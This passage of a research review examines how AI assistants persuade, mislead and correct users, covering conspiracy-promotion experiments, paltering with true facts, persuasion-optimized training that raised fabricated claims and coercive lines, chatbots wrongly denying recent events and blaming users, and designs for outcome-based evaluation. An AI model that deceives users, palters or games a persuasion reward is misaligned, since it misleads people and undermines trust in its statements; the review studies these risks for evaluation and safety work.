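| False claims when promoting | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

In Studies 1 and 2, the AI raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered it, with no significant difference in either study. The researchers had modified the model in Study 1 to rarely refuse requests, but the ordinary version in Study 2 was just as compliant and tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Neither study had a control group that chatted about something else, though the beliefs of such groups had changed little in earlier trials.

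People also rated the AI that misled them more favorably than the one that debunked false theories. In Study 1, they rated the strength of the misleading AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a 10-point scale). They found it more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. Study 2 had similar results, although the difference in trust was marginal. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so the misleading AI agreed with them while the debunking AI contradicted them.

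One sentence in the paper reports the opposite result for all four studies combined, with higher ratings after debunking. This conflicts with the abstract and with the separate results for Studies 1 and 2. The researchers may have mislabelled the groups, or the newer models in Study 4 may have reversed the pattern.

### Where the truth had an advantage

Although the average shifts were similar, large shifts were more common after debunking. In Study 1, 16% of people shifted by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. The scale may explain part of this gap, because the average starting belief was 55, which left more room to fall than to rise.

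False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the conversations promoting these beliefs, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in Study 2 was at first 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, then 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and 10% sure after the correction. However, these corrections came within minutes and included a warning that the first AI had probably misled people, and an ordinary user would get neither the quick correction nor the warning.

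Study 3 tested the simplest safeguard, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promoting a theory raised belief by about two thirds less than in Study 1, while debunking worked about as well as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

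The researchers recruited a separate sample for each study rather than randomly assigning people to the truthful or the unrestricted AI. Study 3's participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two studies, although age didn't seem to affect how much people changed their minds. The instruction to be truthful is a promising safeguard, but it still needs a direct test.

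### Misleading people with true facts

When the truthful AI did argue for a theory, its effect was 64% as large as the effect ordinary GPT-4o had in Study 2. It could do this by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion, a tactic researchers call paltering.

An assistant could tell the manager that doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics to people with flu, and that most of those people recover. Both statements are true, but together they imply that antibiotics cure flu. The assistant would have left out that the antibiotics treat bacterial infections that can follow flu, and that most people recover from flu without antibiotics.

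The promoting AI made mostly accurate claims even when the researchers allowed it to lie. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion still raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2. Checking an assistant's statements individually would miss this kind of deception, so a checker also has to ask whether the statements support the conclusion.

### Newer models and what people would post

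In Study 4, researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
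| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and it refused outright in 15.6% of conversations. The other three models complied. When debunking, they lowered belief by 17.1 points (Claude), 18.5 points (Grok) and 25.3 points (Gemini). Claude raised belief the most of the three but made the fewest false claims, so making more of them did not seem to make a model more convincing. Newer versions, which may behave differently, have since replaced all four models.

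Participants in Study 4 also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. AI models scored whether each post supported or opposed the theory. After debunking, the proportion of people who would probably share a supportive post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against the theory rose by 22.2 points. Promotion had much less effect. The proportion who would probably share a supportive post rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was quite statistically significant.

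In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on what people would post. The researchers also report a ratio of 28 for the full sample, but that sample includes the conversations in which GPT-5.2 argued against a theory it was supposed to promote.

People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, since sharing a false story can damage their reputation. Debunking reduced the sharing of conspiracy theories even among people whose belief hadn't fallen. A correction could therefore stop the manager from sending the false email without changing what the manager believes. But nobody in the experiment published anything, and an email to staff differs from a post signed with one's own name.

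### Persuasiveness against accuracy

The researchers in Study 3 asked the AI to be accurate. Companies could also train or instruct an assistant to be as persuasive as possible, which might make it less accurate. In experiments on 707 British political issues, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence, but this instruction also led it to get more facts wrong. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

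| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and six or seven in the most persuasive kind.

The inaccurate claims probably didn't cause the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But conditions with more inaccurate claims also weren't more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to make many claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

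Persuasiveness and accuracy don't always conflict. Training two openly available models, one small and one large, to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. The greater danger is training that rewards models only for changing people's minds, which made these two 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. An assistant trained this way might convince more managers about antibiotics but give them some made-up reasons.

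### When the user is right and the AI is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who already have the right answer resist a mistaken correction. Students answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and facts and rated their confidence before discussing five of the questions with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, so its errors were planned.

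In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last discussion was always about the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence in that answer averaged 95%. The AI argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of students in conversation, and 17% when it stated its answer without giving reasons.

The table shows how often students gave up the correct answer, depending on how accurate the AI had been in the previous four discussions and whether the researchers had revealed the right answers along the way.

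| | Students learned the right answers | Students didn't learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, AI previously right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, AI previously wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Bare answer, AI previously right | 25% | 19% |
| Bare answer, AI previously wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who learned the right answers became much more cautious with an AI that had been wrong. Among students who did not learn them, the AI's record made no significant difference, and an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded about half of them to give up a correct answer. Two thirds of the students who had seen the AI prove reliable (top left) gave up an answer they had been almost certain of, so a good record makes an assistant's rare mistakes more dangerous.

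Confident students had some ability to tell true corrections from false ones. In the first discussions of the first two experiments, before the AI had a track record, it persuaded 84% of students who were confidently wrong and 57% of those who were confidently right. When students were unsure, true and false arguments worked about equally well, because people who are guessing have no knowledge to check the AI's argument against. A score for pushback therefore has to count mistaken corrections, since many users will accept them.

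In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer was right switched to the AI's wrong answer in 34% of disagreements, while people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer in 48%.

### An AI that makes its own mistakes

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) used an AI that made genuine errors. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to have been over 21 when the picture was taken. Participants then received a judgment from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The AI classified 76.3% of the photographs correctly.

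People who had been nearly certain changed their estimates substantially when the AI contradicted them. Those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who had put it at 90% or more lowered theirs from 97.6% to 77.6%. People with milder opinions that the AI contradicted moved by only about 8 points. On average, the nearly certain group still leaned towards their original answer, which is a sensible response to one contrary opinion.

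The pattern was the same whether the AI was right or wrong, and it hardly changed when the researchers told half of the participants how accurate the AI was. Listening to the AI still helped overall, raising the share of correct judgements from 61.8% to 66.2%. Always agreeing with the AI would have raised it to 76.3%, but only because the AI was better at this task than most participants.

The AI in this experiment gave no reasons. One that explained its mistaken view would probably do more damage, judging by the difference between a conversation and a bare answer in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

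### Wrong answers that replace doubt

AI can also make people with no firm opinion more confident and less accurate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong and let participants decline to answer any of them.

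In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the paper's second main study, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. The effect on declining to answer was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

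Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found something similar with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Their first experiment included 359 people, some of whom could ask an AI that gave the tempting answer about half the time. People who asked it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. On average, participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles without AI, 71.0% when the AI was set to be right, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the AI raised their confidence by 11.7 points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

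In both sets of experiments, people got the advice before or instead of forming their own answer, so the advice didn't correct anything. The results are more relevant to the manager's staff, who may have no opinion about antibiotics before they get the email.

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to put a question to a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, though McVerry doesn't give the size of the effect. This is a reason for caution about friendly corrections, because a conversational manner that may help people accept a true correction would also help them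 accept a false one.

### Assistants that deny recent events

An assistant can be wrong because its information is out of date. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. If a user mentions a later event and the assistant doesn't search for it, the assistant may treat the event as the user's mistake. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT relies on its training data when search is off and can use current sources when search is on.

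In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because the year was 2022. Fortune (2023) reports that when the user insisted it was 2023, the chatbot suggested that the user's phone was faulty or had the wrong date, then said, "You have not been a good user." In 2024, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT said that Joe Biden was still running for president just after he dropped out, and gave the right answer an hour later.

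AI assistants with access to search can still correct users wrongly. In January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about the American capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity said that the question's premise had no credible support and that any reports of it probably came from misinformation. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected that accurate reports already existed and that Perplexity had "wrongly blamed the user" (his *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* quotes the full reply).

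CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the errors more to the decision about when to search than to the age of the training data. Two days after the capture, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question and got the right answer because this time it searched the web. Perplexity said its system had flagged *Wired*'s question as likely fraud and given it fewer resources.

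These cases show that such mistakes happen, but not how often, or how many people believe them. Someone who watched the news conference will probably laugh at the assistant, but someone who has only heard a rumour may drop a true belief, and may also conclude that somebody tried to trick them. Even an AI with up-to-date information can make this mistake, as the one in the Kirk trial did when it denied the murder.

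### Protecting users without weakening true corrections

Anything that makes people distrust an assistant in general will also lead them to reject some of its true corrections. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students learned the right answer after each discussion, and they were unsure about the last question. On that question, an AI that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. Judging by changes in confidence, the unreliable AI lost more influence when its last answer was true than when it was false (p = 0.042). That result comes from small groups and is one of many tests, but it fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a warning about bias weakened accurate corrections.

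Motivation seems to protect people better from faulty advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. PsyPost reports that they rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% without the money and feedback. The incentives also increased the benefit of accurate advice, so they had no obvious downside. Payment helped less in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. In one study, it raised correct answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%, while paid participants without AI reached 33%.

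Checking an AI's answer helps people who do it. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a small warning icon and others a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. The icon didn't reduce trust, and trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the button clicked it, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with. Because the assistant gave false information, the experiment also can't show whether checking would lower trust in true answers.

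A second AI might do the checking. In Study 4 of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues had a correcting AI follow up on conversations in which a first AI had either promoted or debunked a conspiracy theory. The correcting AI reversed the effect of promotion and preserved the effect of debunking. However, it could read the first AI's instructions, so it could see which conversations were meant to mislead, and an AI checking an ordinary assistant for mistakes would have no such information.

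Instructing the model to be truthful didn't measurably weaken its debunking, so this is the easiest safeguard against deliberate deception to justify. It can't help when the model's information is wrong or outdated. For recent events, an assistant could search before contradicting the user, and if it can't search, it could say when its information ends instead of saying that the event didn't happen. These precautions would hardly weaken a correction about antibiotics and flu, because the evidence doesn't depend on recent news.

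## Measuring whether pushback worked

Developers usually test pushback without users. They send a model a fixed set of prompts, each containing a false premise or a challenge to a correct answer. A judge, usually another AI model, then decides whether the model being tested objected. This scoring measures how often pushback occurs, while outcome scoring measures what users believed and did afterwards.

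### What current tests count

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench has 100 questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, three AI judges grade each reply. Green means the model identified the nonsense and declined to engage, amber means it flagged some problems but went along with the premise, and red means it answered confidently. Across the 88 model configurations tested, the share of green grades ranged from 2%, for models such as GPT-4o-mini, to 91%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges agreed about 80% of the time.

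Other tests grade replies differently. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), which puts false premises inside routine tasks, uses four grades, from strong correction to strong compliance. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, a judge scores each false assumption 1 if the reply directly addressed it and 0 if it didn't. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) scores replies from 1 to 5 on how well they clarify a false claim.

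The table shows how these three sets of rules, as written, apply to possible replies to the manager who wants an email saying that antibiotics cure flu.

| Reply | *Knowing but Not Correcting* | *MedRedFlag* | *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the claim is false and writes a corrected email | Strong correction | 1 | 5 |
| Says the claim is false, then writes the false email anyway | Strong correction | 1 | 3 |
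| Leaves the claim out without comment | Weak correction | 0 | 2 |
| Refuses without saying why | Strong correction | 0 | No grade fits |

Two of the three tests would give full marks to an assistant that objected and then supplied the false email. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of AI recommendations, gives up to two extra points for repairing a faulty request after flagging the problem, but none if the model changes the request without telling the user. This scoring better reflects what makes a reply useful, but it still doesn't measure whether anyone reads the reply, believes it or acts on it.

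### From a flag to a changed belief

For the correction to work, the manager has to notice it, believe it, act on it and still remember it next winter. A benchmark can't show any of this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the persona that best resisted pressure on a benchmark didn't measurably improve people's emails.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether readers notice and believe pushback. The researchers collected AI replies to a student who asked for study resources about a false statement. They then recruited 300 people, 100 each for English, German and Chinese, and randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of reply:

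- explicit refutation, such as "is false"
- indirect pushback, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"
- praise or agreement followed by indirect pushback
- praise or agreement alone

Each person read five replies and picked out the best search terms, so their attention was on the task rather than the mistake, as it would be for a manager who just wants an email. They rated each statement's accuracy before and after reading.

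Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably reduced belief. Even after it, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect pushback, both figures were about 29%. The pushback was easy to miss because the replies averaged 46.7 lines and only two or three lines contained any.

Chinese speakers didn't fit the pattern. The researchers hadn't expected their beliefs to change significantly only after replies that mixed agreement with indirect pushback. The study used five statements per language, so the choice of statements may have strongly affected the results. The replies also came from different models, so they differed in more than directness. Because every statement was false, a participant who became suspicious of everything would have looked as if the correction had worked.

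Still, a test that gives each reply one label would have passed both the explicit and the indirect pushback. Across seven models and five languages, 65.3% of replies to such requests pushed back. If all of that pushback had been explicit, and 46.7% of readers had then recognised the statement as false, only about 30% of users would have ended up with the right belief. The real figure is probably lower, since typically fewer than half of the replies that pushed back contained an explicit refutation.

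### Building an outcome measure

A simple measure of outcomes multiplies the share of errors an assistant flags by the share of those flags that users act on. In an invented example, two assistants each receive 100 requests that contain an error. Assistant A flags 90 of the errors, and users act on 30% of its flags, so 27 errors get fixed. Assistant B flags 70, and users act on 60% of its flags, so 42 get fixed. A test that counts only flags would rank A first, although B's users fix 15 more errors.

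The assistants also receive requests without errors, and sometimes flag those too. Suppose each assistant handles 400 such requests, and users accept its false flags at the same rate as its true ones. Each false flag that a user accepts cancels out one fixed error.

| Invented example | Assistant A | B with few false flags | B with many false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
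| Share of flags acted on | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Errors fixed | 27 | 42 | 42 |
| False flags, out of 400 correct requests | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Mistaken corrections accepted | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Net result | 24 | 36 | 18 |

The two assistants tie when B raises 30 false flags, because 42 minus 60% of 30 is 24. Above 30, A is better, because B is also persuasive when it is wrong.

The ranking also depends on how much harm a mistaken correction does. If each assistant raises 10 false flags, but accepting a mistaken correction does five times as much harm as fixing an error does good, both score 12. If the harm is any greater, A scores higher. Someone has to choose this weight, and it should probably be higher for medical advice than for punctuation.

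How often users make mistakes matters just as much. Suppose both assistants still wrongly flag 2.5% of correct requests, but there are 4,000 of these instead of 400. Each assistant now raises 100 false flags. Users accept 30 of A's and 60 of B's, so A scores −3 and B scores −18. Both now do more harm than good, although neither has changed its behaviour. A benchmark made up entirely of false premises can't be used to measure this harm, because it contains no correct requests.

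Making a model object more often can also make it object to true statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that starting models' replies with "Wait a minute" increased pushback against false statements but in some cases also increased false alarms. Zhao and colleagues guard against this problem in live guidance by also scoring what share of an AI's remarks were correct, warranted and well timed.

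Assuming that people accept true and false flags equally often is a little pessimistic. When Jones and colleagues' AI argued against students who were confident in their answers, it persuaded more of those who were wrong than of those who were right. So a study should measure how often people accept true flags and false flags separately.

The multiplication has other weaknesses. The 60% applies only to the errors B flagged, and might fall if B flagged 20 more that it was less sure about. Some users would have caught the error themselves, so the assistant can't be credited with every fix. And an assistant that silently repairs the email gets no credit, because it never flagged the error. Comparing the number of errors left in the finished work with a control group's avoids all three problems. The flag and acceptance rates can then help explain why one assistant did better.

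### What a sound study would need

A study of the flu email and similar requests could work like this:

1. Researchers choose claims that experts can settle, and ask people about them a week earlier among many other questions. They include people who believe a false claim and people who are right to begin with, since only the second group can show the harm from mistaken corrections.
2. They randomly assign everyone to an assistant that corrects mistakes, to the same assistant with instructions to write what it is asked for, or to a good web page on the subject. The page shows whether the AI adds anything to material that already exists.
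3. They keep the email each person decides to send, ask which sentence the assistant objected to, and ask how confident the person now is in the claim. These answers separate people who missed the correction from people who understood and rejected it.
4. A month later, they ask about the claim again and set a new task in which it matters.
5. They analyse everyone they assigned, including those who quit.

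Participants know that nobody will receive the emails they write for a study, and the mock social media posts in the experiments on AI that promotes conspiracy theories have the same weakness. A company could run the same comparison with its own users' real messages, though it shouldn't leave dangerous errors uncorrected to create a control group.

### Vaccine chatbots, intentions and appointments

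Trials of chatbots that encourage vaccination already have many of these features. Three large trials concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. They test persuasion more than correction, since a parent can hesitate without believing anything false, but they show how much the choice of comparison and outcome matters.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of four groups. Two groups spent at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which wrote in its usual style for one group and in short, conversational messages for the other. In both cases it was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. A third group read government leaflets for at least three minutes,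 and a fourth received nothing. The parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year.

Compared with no message, the leaflets raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by a d of 0.53, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational chatbot by 0.33. Without the leaflet group, the researchers could have reported the chatbots as a success. After 45 days, only the leaflets had a detectable effect (d = 0.17), and none of the groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message. Parents had found the usual chatbot more empathetic than the leaflets and spent about 70 seconds longer with it, so neither perceived empathy nor time spent predicted which effect would last.

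Forty-five days may be too short to arrange a vaccination, and the trial was too small to detect a modest rise in uptake, so the chatbot may still have affected behaviour. But the trial does show that a clear rise in stated intentions isn't evidence that behaviour changed.

The trial also shows why dropouts matter. After starting the second survey, 39 parents in one chatbot group and 33 in the other left without giving a final rating, compared with 11 who got no message and 9 who read leaflets. Those who left had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines. The researchers kept all 1,297 participants in the main analysis and estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each person. This works well only if those who left would have responded like those who stayed and had similar recorded answers.

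A larger American trial had a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* recruited 7,368 people in October 2025. Talking to GPT-4 Turbo raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7 points, relative to an unrelated chat. A government brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5 points, which was not significantly less. The brochure and the AI lost similar shares of participants (14.2% and 11.9%, against 5.1% for the unrelated chat), so dropout wasn't limited to long conversations. The results held when the researchers counted dropouts' intentions as unchanged. Some participants didn't have children yet, so it would be years before they could act on their intentions.

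In a trial in China, a chatbot increased HPV vaccinations and bookings but not parents' stated willingness to vaccinate. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 school classes to either two weeks with a vaccine chatbot or the usual local promotion. Of the parents they followed up, 7.1% in the chatbot group had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the other group. The share willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

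Most of that gain was in appointments. Only 17 of the 1,294 daughters in the chatbot group had received a dose, compared with 1 of 1,377 in the other group. The analysis also left out about 19% of the parents in each group, mostly because the researchers lost touch with them. If none of those parents had booked anything, the figures would be 5.7% and 1.5%, so dropouts don't explain the difference.

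The typical session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as in Sehgal and colleagues' trial, so more time with the AI probably isn't why this chatbot did better. The comparison was easier, because the other parents didn't get a leaflet to read. Parents could also ask the chatbot about prices, eligibility and how to book, and 49.1% of them consulted a health professional, compared with 17.6% of the others. Many were already willing and may have needed practical help more than persuasion, so measuring only willingness would have missed the effect.

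### Does outcome scoring reward manipulation?

Rewarding an assistant only for changing minds gives it an incentive to lie. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a small language model with a reward based only on how far it shifted the belief of a stubborn simulated listener. The average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86, but made-up claims also rose from about one per conversation to more than six, and the model began to use coercive lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Hackenburg and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained models for persuasiveness alone.

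Subtracting mistaken corrections doesn't solve this. If the assistant told the manager that a single antibiotic tablet can stop a flu patient's heart, the manager would probably delete the false line. The measure would count one fixed error, even though the manager would now believe something worse.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how much a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour separately from how often it uses manipulative tactics. A test of corrections could do the same, and count an error as fixed only if the assistant gave true reasons and used no manipulative tactics. This requirement is safer than deducting points for false reasons or manipulation, because a model could make up for the lost points by changing more minds. Using outcomes to compare finished assistants is also safer than training assistants on those outcomes directly, though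 a company that picks the highest scorer each time still creates some of the same pressure to manipulate users.

### Does it blame the AI for the user's choice?

It seems unfair to mark an assistant down when a manager understands its correction and freely chooses to send the false email anyway. Randomly assigning managers to the two assistants removes most of this unfairness, because stubborn managers then lower both scores about equally. Asking people what the assistant objected to also shows whether they understood the correction, even if they ignored it.

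The objection is stronger when the decision affects only the user. If someone knows the health risks and still wants a burger, an assistant that explained those risks clearly has done its job, and a score based on what the person ate would reward nagging. For decisions like this, it is better to measure whether the user understood. The flu email is different because the staff who receive it didn't choose to be misinformed.

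### Cost, and simulated users

Studies with people are slower than benchmarks, but they needn't be very expensive. *Pushback in a Haystack* paid its 300 participants $4.50 each, or $1,350 in total, before the survey company's fees. The cost depends mostly on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. If each person receives one correction, about 40 people per group give an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one. Telling 30% from 35% takes nearly 1,400 per group, and following them up a month later costs more.

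Many developers use simulated users, which are AI models instructed to act like people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The AI agent serving them completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. They would probably also accept corrections too easily, which would inflate the share of flags that users appear to act on.

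Two studies looked directly at changes of mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Eight AI models judged 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, without knowing which was which. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the posters was between 0.08 and 0.18. Some models accepted far too many arguments and others rejected too many.

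Replies with more definite wording were somewhat more likely to change people's minds, but the wording had no significant effect on the models. A simulated manager might therefore react the same way to "antibiotics don't work on flu" and "antibiotics might not work on flu", and a test of corrections needs to detect that kind of difference. The models also agreed with one another more than with people, so getting the same answer from several simulators is weak evidence that people would respond that way.

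In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched six models one-to-one with 391 British participants who had read comments on topics such as weight-loss drugs. When given a person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no consistent bias in one direction. Without it, all six failed, even when given the person's age, personality and other details. The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A simulated trial could show most managers becoming slightly less sure about antibiotics when, in reality, a few had dropped the belief and the rest hadn't changed their minds.

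Newer simulators may do better. The one in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) splits each message into separate points and updates a numerical estimate of the user's belief before writing the user's answer. Researchers can compare that number with real people's ratings, which is harder with a model that simply plays a role.

How to validate a simulator depends on its purpose. *SimulatorArena* (2025) checks whether simulators rate assistants as people do, using 909 conversations with 107 participants. Similar ratings could support using a simulator to predict approval, but not to predict whether users stopped believing a false claim. For corrections, researchers would need to show that simulated and real users accept correct flags at similar rates, accept mistaken flags at similar rates, and rank the assistants in the same order.

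Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. That would make outcome scoring affordable for most new models. The one-month follow-up still needs people, because a simulated manager has no experiences during that month, such as catching flu, taking antibiotics and feeling better.
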